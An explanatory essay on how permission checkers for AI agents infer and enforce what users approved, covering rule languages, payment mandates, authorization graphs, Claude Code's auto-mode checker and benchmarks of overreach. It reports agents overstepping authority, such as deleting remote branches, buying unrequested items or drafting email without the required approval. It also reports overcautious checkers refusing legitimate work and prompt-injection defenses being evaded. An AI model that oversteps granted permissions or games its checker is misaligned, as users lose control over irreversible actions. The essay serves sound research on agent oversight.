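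A checker may also need to detect that an expected step did not happen. *Security Considerations and Requirements for Intent-Based Requests in Agentic Systems* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a draft in progress for the internet's main standards body, distinguishes two ways actions drift from a user's intent. An action can break a stated constraint, or an expected check can be missing from the record. If an agent pays for an airport ride without asking the user, an auditor who searches only for forbidden actions will find nothing wrong. To catch the omission, the rule has to require confirmation before payment, and the log has to preserve the order of events.

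### The branch request in four attributes

Suppose the checker has four yes-or-no facts about each branch. A branch is *local* if the copy is on the user's laptop rather than the shared server, *own* if the user created it, *merged* if its changes are already in the main version, and *stale* if nobody has changed it for 90 days. These facts give 2⁴ = 16 kinds of branch. A boundary for deletion is a choice of which kinds the agent may delete, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible boundaries.

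At least two of these boundaries fit "clean up old branches" well. If the user meant clutter on the laptop and "old" means untouched, the agent may delete any branch that is local and stale. If the user meant their own work, wherever it is stored, and "old" means finished, the agent may delete any branch that is the user's own and merged. Each boundary covers four of the 16 kinds of branch.

| Branch | Boundary: local and stale | Boundary: own and merged |
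|---|---|---|
| On the laptop, the user's, merged, stale | delete | delete |
| On the laptop, the user's, unmerged, stale | delete | keep |
| On the server, the user's, merged, changed last week | keep | delete |
| On the server, a colleague's, unmerged, stale | keep | keep |

Only the kind in the top row falls inside both boundaries. The boundaries disagree about six kinds, and both exclude the other nine. A checker that could not tell which boundary the user meant might allow deletion of the first kind, ask about the six and deny the nine. It would protect a colleague's unfinished work on the server in either case, and ask before deleting an experiment that the user had abandoned on the laptop but might want back.

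When a command selects branches by a text pattern, as in Anthropic's case, a checker has to expand the pattern into a list of branches and test each one. It should allow the command only if every branch passes.

Four attributes leave a lot out, so two branches with the same four answers get the same decision even if a colleague announced this morning that she still needs one of them. Defining the attributes also involves choices. Ninety days is arbitrary, and "own" is unclear for a branch that two people worked on.

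### What each form of rule can express

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed systems that let users set their own permissions for agents. Some accept permissions written in ordinary sentences, which a model then has to interpret. Others use more formal rules, which differ in what they can express.

| Form of rule | What it can express | What it cannot express |
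|---|---|---|
| Fixed options | Always, ask or never, for a whole tool | Which branches the tool may delete |
| Structured rules | Limits on a tool and its arguments, such as branch names with a given prefix | Facts missing from the command, such as whether a branch is merged, unless the checker can look them up |
| Programs | Any condition software can compute, including all four attributes | Conditions nobody can compute, such as what the user had in mind |
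| Data labels | Where information may go | Limits on deletion, which sends no information anywhere |
| Signed payment mandates | Shops, items, amounts, budgets and dates | Actions other than purchases, and tastes that do not reduce to listed items |

Fixed options work like the permissions on a phone. With a single setting for deleting branches, the user can allow all 16 kinds, block them all, or be asked each time. The options also have to do what users expect. In tests in May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner set Anthropic's Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", and it created an email draft without asking. When asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. The only other settings were to always allow the tool or to block it, so they could not require Claude to ask first.

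Racioppi's design uses structured rules. Each grant names a tool, limits its arguments, and specifies whether the action runs automatically, needs confirmation or is forbidden. A grant can also cap total use. An agent that passes work to another agent can give it no more authority than it has itself. Racioppi keeps the set of possible conditions small so that the checker can explain every decision with one line per condition.

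Rules this simple cannot check whether a branch's work has been merged before the agent deletes it, because the delete command includes the branch's name but not its merge status. An engineer can work around this by giving the agent a narrower tool, such as Git's standard delete option for local branches, which refuses to delete a branch with unmerged work. Racioppi plans to count the needs that the rules cannot express, but the system is still being built. Racioppi also concedes that such rules limit "authority", not "judgment", because an agent can satisfy every condition and still do something foolish.

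Only one of the 21 systems, AgentSpec, lets users write rules as arbitrary code. Such a rule can query the server and work out all four attributes, so it can express any of the 65,536 boundaries, but few users could write one or check one that somebody else wrote. Data labels solve a different problem. They can stop an agent from sending private records to an outside service to write its report, but users of the surveyed systems can often label only their own request, not the outside data or tools.

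Michael and Roesner checked whether 21 systems require little work from the user, state their rules formally, and enforce those rules without relying on a model's judgement. Each property appeared in 11 or 12 systems, but no system had all three. Most of the systems that require little work have a model write or predict the rules, so the user's protection depends on how well the model understands the user.

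### Signed mandates for payments

Payments are a difficult case because several companies have to check the same boundary, and most of them never see what the user told the agent. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The user may have connected the agent to the shop weeks earlier, and that connection still permits purchases. Because the instruction not to buy stays with the company that runs the agent, the retailer has no reason to refuse the purchase.

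The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, records the user's limits in a signed document, called a mandate, that the other companies can verify. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* separates open mandates, which contain conditions for a future purchase, from closed mandates, which cover one particular cart. A user who will be away signs an open mandate before the agent starts shopping. The agent later signs a closed mandate for the cart it has assembled and presents both mandates. The retailer and the payment companies then check the cart against the user's conditions. Both this check and the screen on which the user signs must use ordinary code, not a language model.

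AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists the conditions a user can set. They can restrict the shops, items, payment methods and dates, set a price range, and allow repeat purchases up to a total budget. In one example, the mandate calls for one pair of shoes, in red or blue, and one pair of socks. A cart with red shoes and the socks passes, but a cart with both pairs of shoes fails, as does one with shoes and no socks. To enforce a total budget, the companies must track earlier payments, so the decision depends on history here too.

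The documentation also describes a user who wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The price limit is easy to write down, but "close to the main stage" has no matching condition, so the agent would have to turn it into a list of particular tickets, which may not be on sale when the user signs. Developers can add new kinds of condition if they define how to evaluate them. A retailer that is unsure can also bring the user back to confirm.

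The agent drafts the mandate, and AP2 does not cover how the agent works out what the user wants. A signature is good evidence that the user agreed to the conditions, but a user in a hurry may sign conditions that misstate their request. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) also points out that mandates do not show that the signed cart matched what the person asked for, and adds that they work only where a merchant has adopted them. A retailer that required a mandate would have refused the shirt order because the user had not signed one, while one that accepted the old connection would have sent the shirt.

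### When the instruction changes

Users often change their minds halfway through a task, and most written rules don't handle this well. Michael and Roesner found that only six of the 21 systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission after setting it, and two of those six allow it only between sessions. If a checker keeps every earlier approval after a change, it may act on one that no longer applies, but if it cancels them all, it will ask the user again about questions they have already answered.

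Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Closure Graph*, propose recording what each approval depends on. Their graph has nodes for what the user has authorized, for facts from trusted sources, and for conclusions that follow from these. An arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. When something changes, the checker reconsiders the nodes that changed, Δ, and every node it can reach from them by following the arrows:

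I = Δ ∪ Reach(Δ)

Changing a detail invalidates only the old value and whatever depended on it. Suppose an agent is booking flights for passengers A and B, and the user moves B's trip to Saturday. B's old date and the flight the agent chose for it are no longer valid. A's booking does not depend on B's date, so its approval stands.

A payment node shows how authority passes along the arrows. Suppose the user has set a $100 limit and the airline quotes $80. The payment has authority only if the quote is current and within the limit, and the limit comes from the user. If the quote rises to $120, the payment loses its authority, and the checker asks the user whether to raise the limit for B. Some consequences need separate approval. If the user pays for a $348 fare with a $500 certificate that gives no change, the agent must ask about losing the remaining $152, even if the user has already approved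 the booking.

The checker's three decisions are close to allow, ask and deny. It authorizes an action when no facts or approvals are missing, and blocks one that breaks a business rule the user cannot override. Otherwise, it looks up the missing facts or asks the user for the missing approvals. It skips any request that the answer to another would settle.

Wang and colleagues tested the graph on 164 simulated airline and retail tasks with three models. The agents made at least one unsafe change in 75 of 492 runs without the graph and in 8 with it. Wang and colleagues also built test cases in which permissions or facts changed just before an action, and allowed the checker up to four answers per case. The graph completed 91.7% of these cases safely. Cancelling every approval after each change completed 37.5%, because the checker used up its answers on things that had not changed. Reusing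 old approvals without checking them completed 25% and led to 702 unsafe cases.

These tests used simulated users, and a developer had to list in advance the facts each action depends on. If the developer leaves out a dependency, an old approval can stay in effect after a change that should have cancelled it.

A record of this kind might have helped Summer Yue, whose instruction to wait was lost to compaction. The graph would have required an approval before the agent could delete anything, and that requirement would have sat outside the text the model reads. Her first "stop" could have withdrawn the agent's authority whether or not the model responded to it. The software would still have had to recognise a message hurriedly typed on a phone as a withdrawal and work out how much of the task it covered.

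## Inferring the boundary from the request alone

Most users give an agent a task by typing a sentence such as "clean up old branches", without first writing rules or signing mandates. A permission checker has to infer from that sentence what they would approve. Some developers have a language model turn the request into rules before the agent starts and enforce the rules with ordinary code. Others have a language model judge each tool call as the agent proposes it.

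### Turning the request into rules

*Contextual Agent Security* (2025) describes Conseca, an early system that writes rules in advance. When a request arrives, a model reads the request, the tools' documentation and some context the developer trusts, then writes a policy for that task alone. Ordinary code checks each proposed action against the policy. If an action violates it, the agent receives the reason and can try something else or ask the user to confirm.

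The model that writes the policy doesn't read the untrusted emails and web pages the agent will come across, so text planted in them can't loosen the rules. But the model also has to write the rules without knowing what the agent will find. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "refund the person who sent me money last week". A plain list of allowed tools would have to include the one that sends money, and would then permit any payment to anyone. The right recipient and amount are in the transaction history, which the agent hasn't opened yet.

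Progent, another system from 2025, sets rules on which arguments an agent can pass to a tool, as well as which tools it can call. It can generate these rules from the user's instructions, and a model can decide after a tool call whether to rewrite them. This lets the rules reflect new information the agent finds, but the tool result that prompts a rewrite may contain an attacker's text.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, do most of the rule-writing before any user turns up. A language model drafts rules from tool documentation, examples of ordinary tasks and records of attacks that got through. A solver, which is a program that searches for logical contradictions, then looks for a gap in the draft:

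∃ r, v: Domain(r) ∧ P(r, v) ∧ ¬A(r, v)

Here r is a possible description of an action and its circumstances, v is the verdict policy P gives r, and A is a safety requirement fixed in advance. If the solver finds a case where the policy's verdict breaks the requirement, the model revises the rules. If the solver finds none, administrators review the rules and freeze them.

The solver can cover every case because ActGov reduces each action to a record with a fixed set of fields, such as whether the task needs the tool and where an argument came from. Code fills in the fields it can compute, and a model fills in those that require understanding language. The model can only choose from a short list of values.

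ActGov uses the user's request to derive the minimum tools and resources the task needs, and blocks everything else. It also applies global rules to every task, such as a ban on outbound messages that originate in planted text. Other rules cover doubtful cases, where the agent must meet a condition before continuing. For example, one user said "cancel my job" and the agent picked the job with the most similar name. The task needs the cancel tool, so the action passes the minimum-permission check. But the link between "my job" and that particular job is weak, and ActGov can require approval in such cases.

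The solver's proof covers the rules, but not whether they match the request. For example, it can prove that "delete only local branches" never permits a remote deletion without showing that the user meant only local branches. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains why this gap is hard to close. A policy translates a request correctly if both allow the same actions in every state the system can reach, and nobody can check this directly because the request is ambiguous.

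In tests with planted instructions, how well such rules worked depended on how predictable the tasks were. In the AgentDyn benchmark, tasks often depend on what the agent discovers along the way. With the model DeepSeek-v4-pro, ActGov cut successful attacks on AgentDyn from 8.6% to 0.7%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also fell, from 76.7% to 60.0%. Under Progent, the agent completed only 21.7%. On AgentDojo, where tasks are more structured, the agent completed more ordinary tasks under Progent (81.6%) than under ActGov (75.5%). The comparison favours ActGov because Zhang and colleagues refined its rules, with human review, on half of each benchmark's attack cases and then tested it on the other half.

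### Certificates for a single request

Zhu and Wang's intent certificate, which can narrow an agent's permissions but never widen them, is a more detailed version of the same approach. It lists the permitted kinds of action, the resources the user named and limits on the effect, along with a confidence score and an expiry time. For the request "create a new entry for yesterday with amount 23.50", the certificate allows one draft entry with that date and roughly that amount, so an agent that submits 2350 fails the check. For "delete record rec-123 because it is a duplicate", it allows the agent to delete only that record, and only after the system has worked out the consequences.

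The system uses the certificate first to hide any tool the request doesn't justify, and then to check the arguments when the agent calls one of the remaining tools. Zhu and Wang tested three models on 54 attack tasks each. Hiding tools helped only somewhat, reducing the share of tasks in which a model proposed something unsafe from between 50% and 93%, depending on the model, to between 44% and 70%. The argument check stopped the remaining unsafe proposals.

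That check is only as good as the limits in the certificate. In a separate test on 55 requests, the same models identified the kind of action the user wanted 73% to 85% of the time, but correctly identified the resources it should affect only 18% to 58% of the time. Identifying the resources matters more for a security boundary. In the branch case, the user clearly wanted branches deleted, and the uncertainty was about which ones.

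When Zhu and Wang ran the whole system with certificates written by the models, it carried out no unsafe actions in 198 trials that involved an attack or an ambiguous request, but it accepted 40 unsafe drafts for later review. In 24 of those, the agent had inflated an amount and the certificate had no adequate limit to catch it. In 108 trials with harmless requests, the system completed none outright. It turned 36 into drafts for review, and most of the others failed because the agent sent a malformed call. Zhu and Wang then rescored the recorded trials under stricter limits, which eliminated the unsafe drafts but cut the useful ones from 36 to 15. Because the system completed no harmless requests outright, the lack of unsafe actions is weak evidence of how it would perform in daily use.

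### Steps nobody foresaw

Rules written in advance fail when the job needs something their author didn't expect. Sapien, Google's successor to Conseca, reduces the problem by letting rules refer to results that don't exist yet. For the refund, its policy requires the agent to read the transactions first, then allows a payment only to someone who appears in them and only for the amount shown. Sapien can also leave some rules to be written later. If the user says "Do the tasks on my TODO list", it at first permits only fetching the list, and writes the remaining rules after reading it. Anyone who can edit the list can then direct the agent, but Tiffany and colleagues argue that the user accepted this by asking the agent to follow it.

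Agents completed slightly fewer tasks when running under Sapien. On AgentDojo, they completed between one and five fewer of the 97 tasks, depending on the model. On 80 runs of a benchmark with longer tasks, they completed 43, against 45 without Sapien. Some of the failures happened because rules were too literal. One rule required the name "London Luxury Hotel", as the user had written it, when the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". A check on a bank payment rejected a change to the user's rent "standing order" because the bank's records listed it as a one-time payment. Other policies left out a tool the agent needed to look something up.

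A wrong refusal does more harm when the agent has no other way to do the job. On the longer tasks, agents got past 84% of Sapien's blocks within one retry. On AgentDojo, only 17 of 54 refused calls led to a call that Sapien allowed. The blocked step there was usually the change the user had asked for, so the agent either repeated it or gave up.

Simpler rules can block even the tools a task needs. Tiffany and colleagues also tested a Conseca-style list of permitted tools, which a model wrote from the user's request. In one task, the user asked the agent to carry out a to-do list that had arrived by email. The model left out the email tool because the user hadn't asked to send any mail, so the task failed when the to-do list called for a reply. ActGov's rules also worked poorly on a benchmark they weren't developed for. With rules developed on AgentDojo, the agent completed 10% of ordinary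 tasks on AgentDyn, compared with 60% under rules made for AgentDyn. ActGov stopped every attack when rules from either benchmark were applied to the other, apparently mostly by refusing nearly everything unfamiliar.

*CapLite* (2026) lets an agent change something only by using values that appear in the user's request, without a model-written policy. If the user describes a recipient without naming them and the address appears only in a tool result, the system asks the user to confirm it. An audit of 25,452 test runs found no change that broke this rule. The request "Clean up old branches" names no branches, so under such a rule the agent would presumably have to ask about every branch it found.

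Vague requests cause the opposite problem in Sapien, which permits every valid reading of a request. If the user says "reply to Bob" and the inbox has messages from two Bobs, Sapien allows a reply to either. It would probably also let the agent delete remote branches, because that is a possible reading of what the user typed. Rules made from a request are therefore much better at stopping actions unrelated to the task, which are what planted instructions usually call for, than at stopping an overeager agent. Tiffany and colleagues leave the decision of when to ask for confirmation to a separate check that can run after Sapien.

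### Judging each action as it comes

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for approval before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic suspected that many had stopped reading them. In March 2026, Anthropic described auto mode, in which a second language model decides instead of the user. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is the default on every plan from release 2.1.283.

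Most actions never reach that model. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file searches, run unchecked, and so do commands the user has specifically allowed. Edits inside the project folder also skip the check because the user can review and undo them through version control. The model checks everything else, including most shell commands, web requests, and changes to files outside the project. Turning on auto mode suspends any earlier rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, since such a rule would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.

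The checker reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not get the agent's explanations, because an agent might win approval by arguing that a target "is definitely agent-owned". It does not get the results of tool calls either, because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. When both were included, the checker did worse on Anthropic's collection of overeager actions. Anthropic also tried a version that read only the tool calls, which missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for. With the chosen design, if an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the checker can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

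Anthropic instructs the checker that "everything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorized" unless the user has approved it. In the branch case, the user asked for old branches to be cleaned up. The agent chose the remote server, the pattern and the mass deletion, so none of those was authorized. By the same standard, "can we fix this?" is a question and does not tell the agent to fix anything.

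Applied to every action, this rule would stop nearly all work, because an agent makes most of the choices in any job. It is workable because auto mode applies it mainly to actions that already look dangerous. According to Anthropic's documentation as of October 2026, hard blocks, such as the one on leaking data, hold whatever the user says. Soft blocks cover destructive actions, and either a listed exception or an explicit instruction can lift them. A general request such as "clean up the repo" is not explicit enough to authorize a force push, which overwrites a branch's history on the server, but "force-push this branch" is.

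An action that matches no block rule can run even if the user never asked for it. Auto mode therefore screens for dangerous overreach, which is only part of what lies outside the approval boundary. An agent that reacts to its user's own pull request, as in the earlier example, would probably not be blocked.

The listed exceptions are Anthropic's guesses about what most users would accept, and it has revised them. The original defaults blocked agents from pushing directly to a project's main branch, but by October Anthropic allowed ordinary pushes to any branch of the repository in use, except those whose names suggest they go live to the public. A user who disagrees can add a standing rule, such as "never force push", to the project's instruction file, which both the agent and the checker read.

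### Mistaking a related remark for consent

The checker works in two stages. The first answers yes or no without reasoning and has instructions to lean towards blocking. The second reasons about whatever the first flags. Anthropic's March 2026 results show what each stage contributes.

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from staff use | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
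| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Reasoning removed about 95% of the false blocks but more than doubled the misses. When both stages agree to block an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer method, so a false block usually leads to just one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode stops and prompts the user.

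The 17% is about nine actions out of 52, so sampling error alone would be compatible with a true rate of roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 actions also come from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed. Outside testing cited in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) put the miss rate as high as 81%.

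In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. In one case, a user had said "Clean up the PR" (pull request), and the checker treated this as permission for a force push. In other cases, the user had approved something similar earlier in the session, and the checker treated that one approval as a general policy. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewriting the checker's instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

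This looks like the same weakness that Zhu and Wang measured. Their models could identify what kind of action a user wanted but not which records it should apply to. Auto mode's checker can likewise find a relevant remark without checking how far it extends. Because a remark like "Clean up the PR" is real evidence of what the user wants, this error is harder to fix through training than a failure to read the conversation.

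### Auto mode compared with manual approval

A 17% miss rate may still be better than people's. In August 2026, when Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans, it published a comparison from real use. The company used sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June, taking only those from accounts that had agreed to such analysis. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was, from 0 to 10, and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

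Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained harm at or above that level that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% for auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity, and it also did better in a separate study in which paid testers encountered a planted dangerous prompt.

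The comparison covers actual work and counts harm the user didn't ask for, which is close to what a boundary should prevent. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic advises people to review actions by hand when they make high-stakes changes to live systems. Anyone who follows that advice will do riskier work under manual approval, which would raise the manual figure even if the two modes were equally safe. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more trivial incidents in auto mode, its share of serious ones would fall for that reason alone. Anthropic was also measuring its own product, with its own flagging system and a model as the judge, in a post that announced the product's wider release. The result makes it plausible that auto mode is safer than the way people typically click through prompts, but the size of the advantage is much less certain.

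Anthropic also reports a test in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into recorded coding sessions and shared the ones that the checker missed. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the checker more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository was public, and explicit rules on where secrets and confidential material may go. On a second set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the improved checker caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. The checker needs both the rules and the information, since it can enforce a ban on publishing private code only if it can identify which repositories are public.

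### Stating the scope

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (November 2026) tested what happens when the rule itself is missing. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, they ran Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 routine operations tasks, which involved canceling computing jobs, restarting services, deleting old build files (artifacts) or cleaning up branches. For each task, the benchmark's answer key lists the objects the agent may change, and an action that touches anything else counts as overreach.

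The three agents submitted 143 overreaching actions, and their checkers approved most of them. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 (54%), Qwen Code's 28 of 35 (80%) and Codex's 78 of 84 (93%). The checkers also blocked 37%, 31% and 10%, respectively, of the authorized actions in the same tasks.

Adding each checker's false-block rate to its miss rate shows how well it distinguishes authorized actions from overreach. A checker that cannot tell them apart and blocks a share b of all actions has a false-block rate of b and a miss rate of 1 − b, which add up to 100%. A sum below 100% is therefore better than chance. The sum is 91% for Claude Code, 103% for Codex and 111% for Qwen Code. Neither Claude Code's checker nor Codex's did much better than chance on these tasks, though the first looks strict and the second looks lax. Yang and colleagues likewise found no statistically significant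 difference between the shares of authorized and overreaching actions that each checker blocked.

The wording of the request also strongly affected how often the agents overreached. When users named the object to change, Claude Code and Codex never overreached, and Qwen Code did so in 3% of requests. When the request gave only a range of ticket numbers and left out the word "my", Claude Code and Qwen Code overreached in 31% of cases and Codex in 75%.

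Yang and colleagues tested whether a stronger model would read such requests more accurately. They sent the recorded actions back to each checker without carrying them out, and then sent them to a stronger model from the same company. Codex's misses went from 77 to 82 and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the checker's second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorized actions, Claude Code's false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

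More information about the objects didn't reliably help either. Yang and colleagues built a checking procedure that could run with any model and tried it in ten settings. On average, it missed 58% of overreaching actions, 62% when they added the results of earlier tool calls, and 59% when they also added each object's current owner and status.

In 132 of the 143 actions, the agent broke a limit that appeared neither in the request nor in anything a tool had returned. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete stale artifacts from a range of tickets. The answer key allowed deleting only the user's own artifacts, but the request didn't mention ownership. Telling the checker that an artifact belongs to a colleague doesn't help unless it also has the rule that colleagues' artifacts are off-limits.

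Yang and colleagues then added a scope statement to each request, for example that the agent may delete only artifacts in the development environment that belong to Alex and to the "auth" component. The statements did not list the permitted objects. The checkers judged the same recorded actions again.

| Agent | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, scope stated |
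|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The figures for the original requests differ a little from those in the live runs because a checker doesn't always make the same decision about the same action. Three checks of the same 24 Claude Code actions produced 13, 10 and 16 misses. The range for Codex comes from two runs with the scope stated.

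Both kinds of error fell, which a checker cannot achieve just by becoming stricter. Facts about the objects also became useful once the checker had a rule to apply to them. In the common procedure, stating the scope cut misses from 58% to 9%, and adding tool results cut them to 2%. Tool results helped most with cancelled jobs, where the command contains only a number and the owner's name appears in an earlier query. With the scope stated, the checker still missed 60% of these cases, but only 4% once it could also read the query results. Auto mode withholds those results from its checker to keep planted instructions out, which leads to errors of this kind.

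Codex's checker rates how well the request authorizes an action and, separately, how risky the action is. It sometimes approved overreaching actions that it had rated as poorly authorized, in effect judging them by the harm they would do rather than by what the user had allowed. In one run, it gave 76 of the 84 overreaching actions a low authorization rating. It blocked all 46 of those that it also rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk, nearly always remarking that the action was small or reversible.

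Stating the scope helped the agents even more than it helped the checkers. In 384 fresh runs with the scope stated, no agent proposed an overreaching action. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. Qwen Code rose only from 21% to 49%, partly because it kept trying to write to a memory file and being refused.

### Whether an unstated limit was a limit

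The main weakness of this experiment is that the scope statements and the labels have the same source. Yang and colleagues wrote the statements from the answer key and confirmed that the statements reproduce the labels for all 389 pairs of request and object they had observed. The low miss rates therefore measure how well checkers apply a complete and correct rule, which is the most favourable case. Real users would leave things out or get them wrong, and Yang and colleagues didn't test incomplete or mistaken statements.

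The result is still informative, because a checker could have failed even when given the rule, and Codex's did in up to a quarter of cases. The experiment also rules out the possibility that the original failures occurred because the models were too weak to judge permissions, since an extra sentence wouldn't then have helped them so much.

A harder objection is that some of the labels may be wrong. A user who asks for stale artifacts to be deleted from a range of tickets may want all of them gone, whoever made them. In that case the checker was right to approve the deletion, and the label is wrong. If we dropped every action that broke only an unstated rule, just 11 of the 143 would remain.

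Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) face the same problem in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*. Their benchmark is related to the one Yang and colleagues used, and some of the same people built both. For each of 69 tasks, they listed by hand the objects the agent should change and those it must leave alone. They reworded the request in 32 ways, some precise and some very vague, without changing either list. A vague phrase such as "the old one" might fit several objects, but only one counts as correct. By this standard, the agents crossed a boundary in 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted.

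The reasonable-agent test from agency law supports only some of these labels. If a request fits several objects equally well, an agent that picks one has no good grounds to believe the user meant it. The agent should have asked, and picking one is overreach even if the guess is right. A request for all the stale artifacts in a range of tickets isn't ambiguous on its face, so any further limit has to come from custom. Most people who share a server would expect an agent to leave their colleagues' files alone, so an unstated limit to files the user owns is easy to defend, while a limit to one software component is much harder to defend if the user gave no hint of it.

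The checkers' true miss rate on the original requests is therefore probably lower than 54% to 93%. How much lower depends on what a user making each request would have approved, but benchmark designers wrote these requests, so there was no user to ask.

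## What a few approvals and refusals can and cannot establish

Someone who uses an agent every day leaves more evidence of what they would approve than a single request does. Each time they answer a permission prompt, they allow or refuse an action, and software can try to infer the approval boundary from those answers. Learning theory, the mathematics of how much can be learned from a set of examples, treats each answer as a label on one case. Its results suggest that a boundary is hard to learn from a handful of labels alone, but less hard for software that starts with some idea of what people want.

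### Counting the boundaries that still fit

In the branch example, the checker receives four yes-or-no facts about each branch: whether it is local, whether it is the user's own, whether it is merged and whether it is stale. That gives 16 kinds of branch. A boundary approves or refuses each kind, so there are 65,536 possible boundaries. If the user answers prompts about three different kinds, each answer rules out half of the remaining boundaries, which leaves 8,192.

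If the agent now wants to delete a branch of a fourth kind, 4,096 of those boundaries allow it and 4,096 forbid it. The split is even for each of the 13 kinds the user hasn't ruled on, because every boundary that allows a given kind is matched by one that forbids it and is otherwise identical. Even after 15 answers, two boundaries remain, one allowing the sixteenth kind and the other forbidding it. A learner that assumes nothing about how the user's answers relate to each other can therefore only memorise them.

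A common assumption is that the user's rule is a list of required attributes. The agent may delete any branch that has every attribute on the list, whatever its other attributes. With four attributes, there are 16 such rules, from "delete anything" to "delete only branches that are local, own, merged and stale". They include both earlier readings of "clean up old branches", "local and stale" and "own and merged".

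Suppose the user first lets the agent delete a branch with all four attributes. The agent learns nothing from that approval, since all 16 rules allow the deletion. The user then approves deleting a branch that is local, own and merged but not stale. This rules out every rule that requires staleness, including "local and stale", and leaves eight rules, one for each combination of the other three attributes.

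How much the next refusal teaches depends on which branch the user refuses.

| Answers so far | Rules left | Kinds all of them allow | Kinds all of them forbid | Kinds in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two approvals | 8 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| Two approvals, and a refusal of a branch that differs from an approved one only in being remote | 4 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Two approvals, and a refusal of a branch that is remote, someone else's and unmerged | 7 | 2 | 2 | 12 |

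The refusal in the middle row must be about the server, because nothing else differs. The one in the bottom row could be about the server, the colleague, the unmerged work or any combination, so it eliminates only "delete anything". Refusals like the one in the bottom row are probably more common in practice, because these attributes tend to go together. A colleague's unfinished branch is usually on the server, so an agent that proposes deleting one gets a single "no" for all three facts. A refusal rarely shows the user's reason, and a short explanation such as "not on the server" would have been more informative than the refusal itself.

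### Conservative boundaries

With seven rules left, the checker could pick the simplest, "delete any local branch", which has one condition and allows eight of the 16 kinds. It could also pick the narrowest, "local, own and merged", which allows only the two kinds the user has already approved.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, illustrates this choice with numbers in Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*. Someone says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category they have in mind, and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. The simplest category that fits is "all odd numbers", which also includes −1 and 9 to the power of 999. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" also fits and includes only nine numbers. "Prime numbers from 3 to 19" is slightly more complicated and includes seven. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" includes the fewest, but it just lists the examples and excludes every new number. Yudkowsky wants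 a learner to find a category that is simple and also includes as little as possible.

Nobody can supply a refusal for every danger. Yudkowsky imagines teaching a machine to make burritos by showing it five good burritos and five things that aren't burritos. A rejected burrito laced with botulinum toxin may not teach it to avoid ricin, and examples of both may not teach it to avoid radioactive iodine. A conservative learner would avoid all three because none of the good burritos contained them. This works only if the learner represents what is in the burrito, since a poisoned burrito can look exactly like a safe one. Similarly, two commands to delete a branch can look alike even when only one of the branches holds the last copy of somebody's work.

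Jessica Taylor's *Learning a concept using only positive examples* does without refusals altogether. The learner estimates b(x), how often each option x turns up in ordinary practice. If a system chooses options with probabilities f(x), its "bits of unnaturalness" are

N = log₂ max_x f(x)/b(x)

No option is then more than 2^N times as likely as in ordinary practice, so for any measure of harm that is never negative, the system's expected harm is at most 2^N times the expected harm in ordinary practice. At three bits, the limit is eight times.

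Taylor points out that even a harmless new method looks unnatural, so the system could end up unable to act. Small departures also add up. Ten independent choices at one bit each make ten bits, so a harm that depends on the whole sequence could reach 1,024 times its ordinary level. Taylor also considers assuming that the examples are random draws from the set of acceptable things, but finds this too strong. For an agent the assumption is false, because users rule only on the actions the agent proposed.

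### Whether this is only a penalty on false acceptance

In the discussion below Arbital's page, one reader suggests that a conservative boundary is just an ordinary classifier with a large penalty for false acceptances. The learner would minimise roughly 100 times its false-acceptance rate, plus its false-rejection rate, plus a complexity penalty. On this view, the idea adds nothing because engineers already know how to build such a classifier.

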